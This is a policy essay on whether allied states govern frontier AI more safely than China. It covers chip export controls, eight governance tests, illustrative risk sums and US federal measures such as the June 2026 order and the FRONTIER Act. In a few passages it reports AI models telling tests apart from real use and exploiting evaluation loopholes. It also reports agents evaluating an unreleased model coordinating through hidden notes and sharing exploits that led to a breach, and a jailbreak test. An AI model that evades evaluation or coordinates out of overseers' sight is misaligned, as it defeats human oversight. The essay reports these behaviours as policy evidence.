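# Whether allied states govern frontier AI more safely than the states excluded from compute

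## The argument for keeping compute among allies, and the premise it needs

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability any developer has reached. Developers train one by running a very large number of calculations over text, images and other data. The total number of calculations, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), is the model's training compute. Training produces the model weights, a file of learned numbers. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it, for instance by training away the developer's safeguards.

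More training compute has so far meant more capable models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts the training compute for OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, ten thousand times the figure for GPT-2. Training at that scale takes data centres full of specialised chips, and very few companies can make those chips or the machines that produce them. Many steps in the supply chain have only one to three suppliers worldwide, whereas the sensitive nuclear goods under international export control have at least six manufacturers each. The chip suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Governments can stop chips at the border far more easily than software. Since October 2022, US export controls have required sellers to get a licence before they ship advanced AI chips to certain countries.

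The US introduced export controls on AI chips mainly to hold back rival powers, especially China. Some defenders of the controls now also argue on safety grounds that the chips should stay with the US and its partners, because those states are less likely to let AI cause a catastrophe. A catastrophe here means mass casualties or comparable harm, whether from people misusing a model or from loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop a system that acts against their intentions.

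### Who is supplied and who is denied

Buyers in the UK, Japan and most of the EU need no licence, and the UAE and Saudi Arabia buy large quantities under deals with Washington. The excluded states are those under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Of these, only China has laboratories near the frontier, so "excluded states" in practice means China.

The exclusion is no longer complete. Until January 2026, the US Commerce Department presumed that it would refuse export licences for China. A rule published in the Federal Register (2026) on January 15 replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but not the newest. The ceiling is 21,000 units of "total processing performance", Commerce's measure of chip speed. The exporter must show that the export will not delay orders from US customers,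 that shipments of the product to China will not exceed half of those to US customers, that the buyer screens its remote users, and that an independent US laboratory has checked the chip's performance. None of these conditions concerns how the buyer tests or safeguards the models it trains.

China still cannot legally buy the newest AI chips, but companies can seek licences to sell it older ones. Between December 2025 and May 2026 they asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and the US Commerce Department approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) lists 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000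 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the licence records are labelled "Approved, not shipped", so these figures don't measure deliveries. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed products to China in its third quarter, but Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that it had stopped shipping them by mid-November.

Chinese companies could also rent access to chips they could not import, but a new rule closes much of that route from November 19, 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, requires a data centre anywhere in the world to have a licence for its chips if it supplies significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another embargoed country. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote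 Access and Advanced IC* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of processing performance, or about 570 chips at the January ceiling. The rule also requires a licence for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for US-owned buyers. Commerce's stated reason is the risk of chips leaking onward from those five countries, not the countries' AI laws.

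### The safety case for concentration

Belfield makes the safety case as a designer of institutions. The case also appears in Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published that May by an American company that competes in the field with its Claude models. Neither sets the argument out as a list, but together they supply the following steps.

1. Frontier models can cause a catastrophe, or soon will be able to, and the harm would not stop at the border of the state that hosted the training.
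2. Nobody can train such a model without large numbers of advanced chips, and the US and a few allies control the supply.
3. Denying a state those chips therefore keeps its developers well behind the frontier.
4. At equal capability, allied states are less likely than excluded states to let a catastrophe happen.
5. A clear lead gives developers in allied states time for precautions that a close race would squeeze out, and they use that time.
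6. The controls do not create new dangers large enough to cancel the gain.

If all six hold, keeping the chips among allies lowers catastrophic risk.

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the UN's nuclear inspectorate, that would set standards for how states regulate frontier training and certify the states that meet them. Domestic rules would start by requiring developers to notify the government before a large training run, and could grow to include official approval, security requirements, audits of data centres and independent tests that a model must pass before release. Members of a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would refuse to export state-of-the-art chips in quantity to any state without a certificate. The purpose is to keep training out of states where it is "more likely to be unsafe and insecure". Chips go out of date within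 a few years at most, so a state could not get around the export controls by stockpiling them.

Belfield would supply chips to states according to whether they regulate frontier AI, not whether they are US allies. He names the UAE and Saudi Arabia as large importers that had no effective regime for frontier AI when he wrote, and he would admit China if it could give verifiable assurances, though he expects an agency of US allies to come first. In effect, his proposal would guarantee the fourth step of the argument by making regulation a condition of getting chips. That is much easier to defend than the policy the US has followed, which supplies states for other reasons, so its defenders have to assume that those states govern AI well.

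The US came closest to a worldwide system with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which the Biden administration issued in its last week. It divided the world into three tiers. The top tier was the US and 18 partners, which CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025) lists: ten EU members, the UK, Norway, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies from these places could receive chips with little formality. Most other countries, including 17 EU members and both Gulf states, were in a middle tier that had limited ways to get chips, such as through approval of individual data-centre operators. China and the other embargoed states remained excluded.

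The trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, in *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, describes the aim as giving access to destinations willing to accept "certain safety and security mitigations". Under the regulatory text, in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a top-tier buyer had to promise not to pass the chips on to outsiders or rent them to outsiders for training the most advanced models. Those promises guard against diversion, but a buyer in France or Japan made no promise about testing its own models before release. The rule therefore relied on a country's place on the list instead of evidence of safe conduct.

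Exporters had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the Framework, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. The November 2026 rule formally rescinds both the Framework and a special control on the export of model weights, neither of which ever operated. The law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) records that export controls were first used to restrict foreign access to a frontier model in June 2026, against Anthropic and through a different mechanism. The remaining rules are licence requirements for particular countries and customers, with no general theory of which states deserve chips.

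Anthropic wants tighter controls. Much of its paper concerns repression and military power. Anthropic fears that the Chinese Communist Party would use the best models to automate surveillance and attack other countries' networks. Those are serious reasons to withhold chips, and they could stand even if allied states were no better at preventing accidents. The paper gives less space to safety. Anthropic argues that a close race would push companies in the United States and China to release models without prudent testing and make governments reluctant to regulate, and that Chinese laboratories already take fewer precautions. By its account, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. It also cites a test by CAISI, the US government body that examines frontier models, which used a common trick for getting past refusals. A model from the Chinese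 company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models.

Anthropic competes with the laboratories it criticises and would gain if they lost access to chips. But the 94% and 8% figures come from CAISI, and the gap between them is too large to dismiss. However, the figures measure how particular companies' models behave and are not evidence about Chinese or American law.

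The third and fifth steps also have problems. Anthropic concedes that US models were only "at least several months" ahead in May 2026, after more than three years of controls. It blames smuggled chips, rented data centres abroad and distillation (training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities). Anthropic, which has an interest in the outcome, forecasts that the lead could grow to between 12 and 24 months if governments closed these loopholes.

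Even if the lead does grow, developers still have to use it to improve safety. In Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, several American laboratories share the frontier, and a lead over China would not stop them from racing each other. Belfield ranks three kinds of Western project on safety and puts private companies, which the allies rely on at present, behind both a national project and a joint project of the US and its allies. He argues that companies face market pressure to deploy quickly and would not bear all the harm if something went wrong. He offers the ranking as a contribution to an open debate and does not support it with data.

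### What "safer" compares

The title question is about the fourth step, where the words "less likely to let a catastrophe happen" cover at least three claims. The first is that allied states have better laws, which require developers to look for dangers and act on them. The second is that developers in allied states take more care, whether or not a law makes them. The third, which ultimately matters most, is that models built in allied states are less likely to lead to disaster. Belfield's certificate would assess laws and Anthropic's figures describe developers, but both Belfield and Anthropic want to draw conclusions about outcomes.

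Strict laws and careful developers are not always found in the same state. A strict statute changes nobody's conduct if the state has no frontier developer for it to bind. Companies may also be careful under a government that requires nothing of them, but that care lasts only as long as they choose to fund it. Belfield (2024) listed China alongside the US, the EU and the UK as places where regulation of frontier AI was already government policy, and the US entry rested largely on an executive order that a later president has rescinded. Someone could therefore accept everything Anthropic reports about the laboratories and still doubt that the allies lead on law.

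Good laws and careful developers can also fail to prevent harm if security is weak. Belfield cites a scale of five security levels from RAND, an American research institute, and reports that no AI company then met the third, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders. A thief who takes the weights of a thoroughly tested model gets its capabilities and can remove the safeguards. Any resulting catastrophe might happen far from the state that trained the model, though that state's weak security would have made it possible.

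Outcomes can also mislead in the other direction, which is why the premise includes "at equal capability". A laboratory whose models are too weak to help anyone build a weapon will have a clean record even if it is careless. The US has the most capable models and so the most chances to go wrong. Neither side has had an AI catastrophe, so the comparison has to rest on laws, conduct and security, and on guesses about how each would hold up as models improve.

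The premise is also comparative. It requires only that catastrophe be less likely when an allied state hosts models of a given capability than when an excluded state does. If the chances were 5% and 8% (both figures are invented), allied governance would be appalling, but the premise would still be true. A list of American or European failures therefore can't settle the question without a similar look at China's, and vice versa. The size of the difference matters too, because controls encourage smuggling, give China a reason to build its own chip industry and worsen US-China relations. A very small gain in safety might not justify these effects.

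Concentrating frontier AI in fewer hosts can lower risk even if all the hosts are equally safe. If each of two hosts independently carries a 5% risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, and keeping the second host away from the frontier brings it back to 5%. This is a fair argument for having few hosts, but it doesn't favour allies, and it applies equally to chips for Abu Dhabi and chips for Beijing. To justify supplying some foreign states and refusing others, a government also needs the premise that the states it supplies would govern frontier AI more safely than the states it refuses.

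The argument requires that each state supplied with chips govern frontier AI more safely than the excluded states. The allies could be safer than China on average even if their newest member is not, which matters when deciding whether to export chips to that member. Differences between companies raise a similar difficulty. If the most careful and most careless developers in one country differ by more than the typical American and Chinese developers do, nationality is a poor guide to who should have the chips, even if the allies are safer on average.

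## Which measures of governance matter for catastrophic risk

A state can regulate AI strictly and still do little to prevent a catastrophe. Rules on biased hiring software, copyright or deepfakes address real harms, but a developer could obey all of them and release a model that helps someone make a pathogen. Comparing allied and excluded states therefore requires a list of measures that affect the risk of mass casualties.

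The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), covers three dangers that could become catastrophic: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models before release because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

Harm can arise in several ways. A user may get dangerous help through the developer's service. A thief may copy the weights, or the developer may publish them for anyone to download. A model may act against its developer's intentions, perhaps before release, while the developer's staff are using it.

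### Eight tests

The tests below cover those routes. They include enforcement and durability because a good rule achieves nothing if developers can ignore it or the next government drops it.

| Test | Path to catastrophe it blocks | What an outsider can look for |
|---|---|---|
| Binding duties on developers | A developer skips precautions that cost time or money | A law in force, with penalties, that covers the most capable models |
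| Independent pre-release testing | The developer misses or plays down a dangerous capability or a weak safeguard | Results from a tester the developer does not control, dated before release |
| Legal power to stop a release | The developer knows of a danger and releases the model anyway | A named authority with the power, and the grounds on which it may act |
| Security of weights | Criminals or a foreign state steal the model and remove its safeguards | Security requirements, outside audits, known breaches |
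| Control over irreversible release | The developer publishes weights that nobody can recall, and someone turns them to a weapon or an attack | Rules or decisions that make publication depend on tests for misuse |
| Incident reporting and whistleblower protection | Early signs of misuse or loss of control stay inside the company | Reporting deadlines, an office that receives reports, a ban on retaliation |
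| Enforcement record | Developers treat the rules as optional | Inquiries, orders and fines against frontier developers |
| Durability when governments change | Protection lapses while models grow more dangerous | Whether a measure rests on a statute, an executive order or a company's consent |

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) points out that a binding rule and a voluntary guideline can describe the same precaution. The guideline is sometimes more detailed, but a company that ignores it faces no penalty. Statutes can also be ineffective if they create a duty but leave its operation to later rules.

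Pre-release testing has become harder to do well. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers can miss a dangerous capability. A government test that finds no dangerous capabilities is still useful evidence that a model is safe, but it doesn't prove it.

Testing also cannot stop a dangerous release if the developer may release the model whatever the result. In April 2026 Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release because of its ability to find software vulnerabilities. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by a Washington research institute, notes that no authority could have compelled that decision and that another company might have decided differently. The grounds on which officials can block a release matter too. A censor's legal power to block a chatbot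 over its political answers helps prevent catastrophe only if someone also checks for dangerous capabilities.

Theft and publication of weights have much the same effect. A developer can suspend a model or repair its safeguards on its own servers, but not on copies running on other people's machines. Because one theft could undo the protections that the other tests measure, adding the eight tests into a single score would be a mistake. Weight security is also the hardest to judge from outside, because companies keep the details private and thieves have no reason to disclose a theft.

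Most frontier AI laws are new, so enforcement records are short. An absence of fines may mean that developers comply or that nobody is checking, and evidence that a regulator has demanded documents or opened inquiries helps distinguish the two. The precedent on durability is clearer. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which Belfield had counted as US regulation, lasted only until January 2025. A legislature has to vote to repeal a statute, but a government can also leave the statute in place and underfund the office that enforces it. Rules can also change without an election, since ministries in a one-party state can rewrite their own.

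### What frontier AI rules have in common

CSIS compared nine frameworks, following them up to June 2026. Six were bills from US states. The other three were the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, the Seoul commitments (voluntary pledges that AI companies made at a summit in May 2024) and a proposal by Anthropic. Four measures recur across them:

- The developer writes a safety framework, a policy setting out the severe risks it considers and how it will handle them.
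- It publishes the framework, if necessary with parts blacked out.
- It assesses whether its models have dangerous capabilities.
- It takes steps to reduce the risks it finds.

These four measures meet the test of binding duties when they are written into statute. They require a company to consider catastrophic risks and say publicly what it will do, so outsiders can hold it to what it said. But they let the company judge its own models, and there is less agreement on rules that would take that judgment away.

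Every framework except Anthropic's asks for security measures, and all but the Seoul commitments and New York's RAISE Act protect whistleblowers. Most require incident reports. New York allows 72 hours to file one and California allows 15 days, but both allow only 24 hours when people are in imminent danger. California and New York legislators removed a requirement for outside testing before their bills became law, while Illinois kept it. The EU code requires outside testing with exceptions, for instance when a developer cannot find qualified evaluators.

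Measures to stop a model have fared worst. Only one of the six state bills, California's S.B. 1047, required developers to be able to shut a model down, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. An early version of the RAISE Act would have forbidden developers to deploy high-risk models, but legislators removed the ban. CSIS attributes the loss of these provisions largely to industry opposition and calls the surviving measures a minimum common denominator.

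The same duty can also cover very different numbers of models, depending on its compute threshold. The EU's strictest obligations start at 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, while the California and New York laws start at 10²⁶ and apply only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. As of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that three models were above the higher threshold and about fifteen were between the two.

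None of the nine frameworks is Chinese, so the comparison cannot show that China requires less. It is good evidence of what American and European lawmakers can agree on.

### Why national AI rankings are little help

Several organisations rank countries on AI, and either side may be tempted to cite the rankings as evidence. The *Government AI Readiness Index 2025* (Iida, Rahim and colleagues, 2026), from the consultancy Oxford Insights, scores 195 governments on 69 indicators. It ranks the US first, the UK third and China eighth, which seems to support the view that allied states govern AI more safely.

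The index, however, measures how far a government can "harness AI to benefit the public". Its six headings include the use of AI in public services, the strength of the local AI industry and computing infrastructure. Receiving more chips will tend to raise a country's score, so using the ranking to decide who deserves chips would be circular. Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) classes the index as a measure of AI development and adoption, not of governance.

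The order changes under "governance", one of the six headings, where Saudi Arabia scores 93.21, the UK 92.27, China 91.14, the US 82.50 and the UAE 72.50. These scores don't show that China governs AI better than the US, any more than the overall ranking shows the opposite. The heading covers governance principles, the public sector's own practices and the general environment for compliance. A government can do well on all three without anyone testing a frontier model or being able to stop its release.

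The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) measures governance more directly but is hardly more relevant to catastrophic risk. It scores 135 countries on inclusion and diversity, ethics and sustainability, labour and skills, trust and safety, and AI in public services. Norway, which has no frontier developer, ranks first. A companion methods paper, *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), ranks the UAE 55th, although Iida and colleagues rank it 19th for readiness.

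The number of AI laws a country has passed is also a poor measure of governance. The US passed 25 AI-related laws between 2016 and 2025, the most in the G20, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *AI policy how are governments responding*. Yet it has no comprehensive federal AI statute. The count comes from searches of legislation for terms such as "machine learning", and Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026) warns that one broad law can matter more than many narrow ones. National strategies and ethics principles are even weaker evidence. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes its tally of strategies as a record of intent, not of progress.

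*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), written for the World Internet Conference, contains the assessment closest to the eight tests. It grades 24 countries under 22 headings, using public evidence up to August 2026, and publishes the criteria for each grade. Passing a rule does not count as implementing it. For example, a country can get one of the top two grades for control over deployment only if an authority has moved to suspend, withdraw or restrict an AI system since 2024.

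Only 5 of the 24 countries reached those grades for deployment control, and 6 did for incident reporting. The sample includes 13 high-income countries, among them the US, the UK, France, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. At least eight of the 13 therefore lack stable controls on deployment, which is evidence against assuming that rich partners of the US have deployment under control.

But this assessment also mixes catastrophic risk with ordinary regulation. It counts a data-protection authority's decision against a chatbot as regulatory action on AI, even if the case doesn't involve weapons or loss of control. It has no separate heading for weight security or durability. The contributors include staff of Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, which have an interest in China's grades, though readers can check the grades against the published criteria. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh decline to combine the grades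 into national scores or a ranking.

### How much a difference in governance is worth

A simple calculation shows why the tests matter to the argument for denying chips. All the numbers in it are illustrative. Suppose that each bloc has some chance of reaching a dangerous level of capability, and that once it does, there is some chance that its governance fails to contain the danger. Multiplying the two gives the bloc's expected failures, and adding the blocs together gives the total:

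expected failures = (excluded capability × excluded failure rate) + (allied capability × allied failure rate)

Suppose also that denying chips to the excluded bloc lowers its chance of reaching dangerous capability from 0.4 to 0.2, and that selling those chips to allied buyers instead raises the allies' chance from 0.5 to 0.7.

| Failure rates | Total without denial | Total with denial |
|---|---|---|
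| Excluded 0.3, allied 0.1 | 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.17 | 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.13 |
| Both 0.2 | 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.18 |
| Allied 0.1; excluded 0.3, rising to 0.6 under denial | 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.17 | 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.19 |

In the first case the premise holds, and denial reduces the risk by 0.04. That reduction is the capability moved (0.2) times the difference between the failure rates (0.2), so halving the difference would halve the benefit to be weighed against the policy's drawbacks. After denial, the allies account for more than half of the remaining risk (0.07 out of 0.13), so their own governance matters more than before.

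If failure rates are equal, denying compute shifts the danger from the excluded bloc to the allies without reducing it. Denial could still help if the allies did not take up the capability that the excluded bloc lost. Holding the allied chance at 0.5 would lower the total to 0.14, but this only repeats the argument for having fewer hosts.

In the last case, denial makes the excluded bloc more careless. Developers short of chips might cut back on safety testing to keep up, or publish their weights to win users they cannot serve themselves. Denial then does more harm than good, even though the allies are much safer throughout. This happens only if the excluded bloc's failure rate rises from 0.3 to above 0.5, so a modest decline in Chinese safety practice would shrink the benefit of denial without cancelling it.

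The sum assumes that every failure is equally bad and that no capability passes between the two blocs. The second assumption would fail if model weights were stolen or published, because the excluded states could then regain capability that denying them compute had shifted to the allies.

It also gives the allies a single failure rate, although the extra chips may go to a state that is less safe than the rest. Suppose the allies' original 0.5 keeps its failure rate of 0.1, but the additional 0.2 goes to a newly supplied state with the excluded bloc's rate of 0.3. The total is then 0.05 from the original allies, 0.06 from the new state and 0.06 from the excluded bloc, or 0.17, the same as without denial.

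## US federal policy after the rescission of Executive Order 14110

The most capable models are American, so the case for keeping chips among allies depends on the United States more than on any other country. For nearly fifteen months, Executive Order 14110 required developers to tell the federal government about their most powerful models. President Trump ended that requirement in January 2025, and no federal statute has replaced it.

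### What the order required

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Its main reporting requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if they were trained mainly on biological sequences. A company training such a model had to tell the government about the training, how it protected the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to elicit dangerous behaviour. Companies also had to report very large computing clusters.

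Biden based the order's reporting requirements on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president demand information from companies for national defence. This allowed him to impose them without a vote in Congress, and Trump could revoke them the same way. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) dates the rescission to January 20, 2025, Trump's first day back in office.

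The rescission of Executive Order 14110 removed only a limited safeguard. *New U.S. AI Executive Order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security*, by the law firm Linklaters, refers to "testing and reporting requirements", but the order gave no agency the power to block a release, however alarming the test results. It also covered very few models while it was in force, since Epoch AI estimates that only three exceeded its main threshold even in May 2026. If the reporting duty had survived, it would matter more now, because the government could demand the test results for those three models even if their developers did not want to share them.

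### CAISI and its agreements

Federal testing of AI models continued after the order was rescinded. The Biden administration had set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. The Trump administration kept the institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) calls this a sharp change for a White House that had prioritized speed over guardrails.

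Those five companies account for most frontier AI development in the United States, though Meta is not among them. No law requires them to take part. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for telling the public about the tests. Outsiders often cannot learn which dangers CAISI looked for in an American model, or whether the developer changed anything as a result.

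CAISI has been more open about foreign models than about unreleased American ones. It published the DeepSeek figures that Anthropic cites, and it has also tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. As a result, the US government's evidence of carelessness in Chinese laboratories is public, while its evidence about unreleased American models mostly stays with the government and the developer.

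### The order of June 2, 2026

In the spring of 2026 some officials spoke of an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, referring to the agency that decides whether a new medicine may go on sale. The lobbying firm BGR writes in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that Trump was due to sign an order on May 21 but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. The newsletter article *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026) quotes Trump as wanting nothing "that's going to get in the way of that lead".

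President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. The higher-education technology association EDUCAUSE reports in *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* that the draft asked for models up to 90 days before public release, and that the final version cut this to 30 after industry representatives argued that a longer review would slow their products. However, Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, notes that the signed text is nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on May 22. These accounts can both be right if the length of the review was almost the only change, or if the 90 days came from an earlier version. The May draft had already ruled out licensing, so companies were free to decline the review even before it was shortened.

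The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a sequence:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, develop classified benchmarks of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. They also set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is building is covered. The director of the NSA decides.
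3. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The aim is to let defenders, such as operators of critical infrastructure, use the model before attackers can.

The 30-day period ends when the model is released to trusted partners. If the public gets access later, officials may have the model for more than 30 days before it goes on general sale.

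Under Section 3(c), nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. A developer can decline to take part, or it can take part, learn that its model is dangerous and release it anyway without breaching the order. The government has other ways to stop a model. That same month it used export controls, a power the order did not supply, to make Anthropic suspend Claude Fable 5.

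The order is also limited to cybersecurity, as the law firm Cooley notes in *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models*. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen is covered only if it is also good at hacking. Very capable models will often be good at both, but the order does not call for testing their biological capabilities, though CAISI may do so under its own agreements. The Congressional Research Service sees a wider shift from "AI safety" under Biden, which included trying to give models human values, to "AI security", meaning protection against threats such as cyberattacks.

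The law firm Ropes & Gray stresses that an intelligence agency, not a civilian regulator, makes the final decision. Because the benchmarks are classified, developers may not know in advance whether a model will qualify, and outsiders cannot comment on the criteria. Secrecy does prevent developers from training a model to pass the test, and it avoids publishing a list of the most worrying cyber tasks, which could help attackers. These are reasons to hide the test questions, but they do not explain why the public should not know which companies take part or what happens when a model does badly.

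### A finished framework that nobody outside can read

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and they finished at about the deadline. On August 4 the White House went over it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. The administration decided not to publish the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out that the order classifies the benchmarks and the threshold but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

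Outsiders know about the framework only through unnamed sources. According to Nolan, it covers closed models that show state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national-security risks, but one person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined either condition. Companies are to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible, and officials from different agencies will review them. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and the developer's own employees may have only limited use of it.

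That last rule could matter a good deal because companies often use a new model internally for weeks or months before they sell it. OpenAI's researchers traced a breach of the AI company Hugging Face to early May 2026, when agents evaluating an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. Over time they shared partial exploits and divided the work. A review of a nearly finished product would probably come too late to catch behaviour like this, even if it stopped employees from using the model for its last 30 days.

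The framework appears not to cover open-weight models. If so, it leaves out models that cannot be withdrawn once released, including those from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI that most worry US officials. A voluntary American scheme could hardly have bound those companies anyway. It could have invited American developers to submit open-weight models, but Nolan found that even companies working with open weights did not know whether they could.

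Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) could not establish whether any foreign government would count as a trusted partner. The EU declined to comment and the UK did not respond. Most allied governments may also not know how the US, their leading member, reviews its models, which is a bad sign if the allies are to govern frontier AI as a group.

In September, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) described a coalition of left and right that wanted the framework's text published. On September 10, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) confirmed that the White House had not released it. No participant list or review results appear to be public. Companies may well have submitted models since August, but outsiders cannot check how many, or whether a review has ever delayed a release.

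### The order against state AI laws

The administration declined to set duties of its own and tried, first through Congress, to stop the states from setting any. In the summer of 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a ban on state AI laws from the budget bill, and that December Republican leaders left a similar provision out of the annual defence bill. According to Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025), the December proposal would have overridden most state AI laws without replacing them with federal rules.

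Trump signed an executive order on December 11, 2025 to discourage state AI laws, which a president cannot repeal. The order directs the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considers most burdensome. States that keep those laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order also calls for a proposal for a national law. The only American legal duties aimed directly at catastrophic risk are in the frontier model statutes of California, New York and Illinois.

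The clearest result in court so far concerns Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which xAI challenged in a lawsuit that the Justice Department joined, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Striking down that law would have little effect on catastrophic risk, because no one would expect it to prevent a pandemic or a loss of control. The order still makes frontier statutes less secure, because a legislature that passes one now has to expect a federal lawsuit.

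In March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a single national standard. The law firm Proskauer notes that the White House wanted a law by the end of the year.

### Two attempts at a federal statute

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The act would freeze state laws on AI development for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In exchange, frontier developers would take on federal duties. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that licensed private organisations would audit developers twice a year and whenever the director of CAISI asked. The auditors could refer violations to the attorney general,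 and would have to if a catastrophe seemed imminent.

These duties would have expired after three years. The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would also have established CAISI in statute and required it to "measure and mitigate national security risks". A later president could then not have abolished the centre without Congress. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called the draft the best chance yet of significant federal action, but groups representing industry, civil society and labour opposed it.

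Obernolte and Trahan then turned the part on catastrophic risk into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), and introduced it on July 23 with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tier above it in this table.

| Developer | Who counts | Main duties |
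|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model by the day of release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year; report on the risks of internal use, normally every three months |
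| Very large | Also had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion over three years | Hire a government-licensed assessor, who reports at least every six months |

The yearly auditor checks whether a company has followed its own framework. The licensed assessor has the harder job of judging whether the framework and the company's precautions are good enough. Violating the reporting rules could cost a developer up to $1 million a day. Critical incidents include the theft of model weights. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this raises catastrophic risk and happens outside tests designed to provoke it. Unlike the June order, the bill covers biological and chemical weapons and loss of control as well as cyberattacks.

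The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order suspending or restricting a developer's training, release or internal use of a model, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong. The critique questions whether the bill adequately equips the new office. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write all the required regulations, and would then license assessors and review every incident report.

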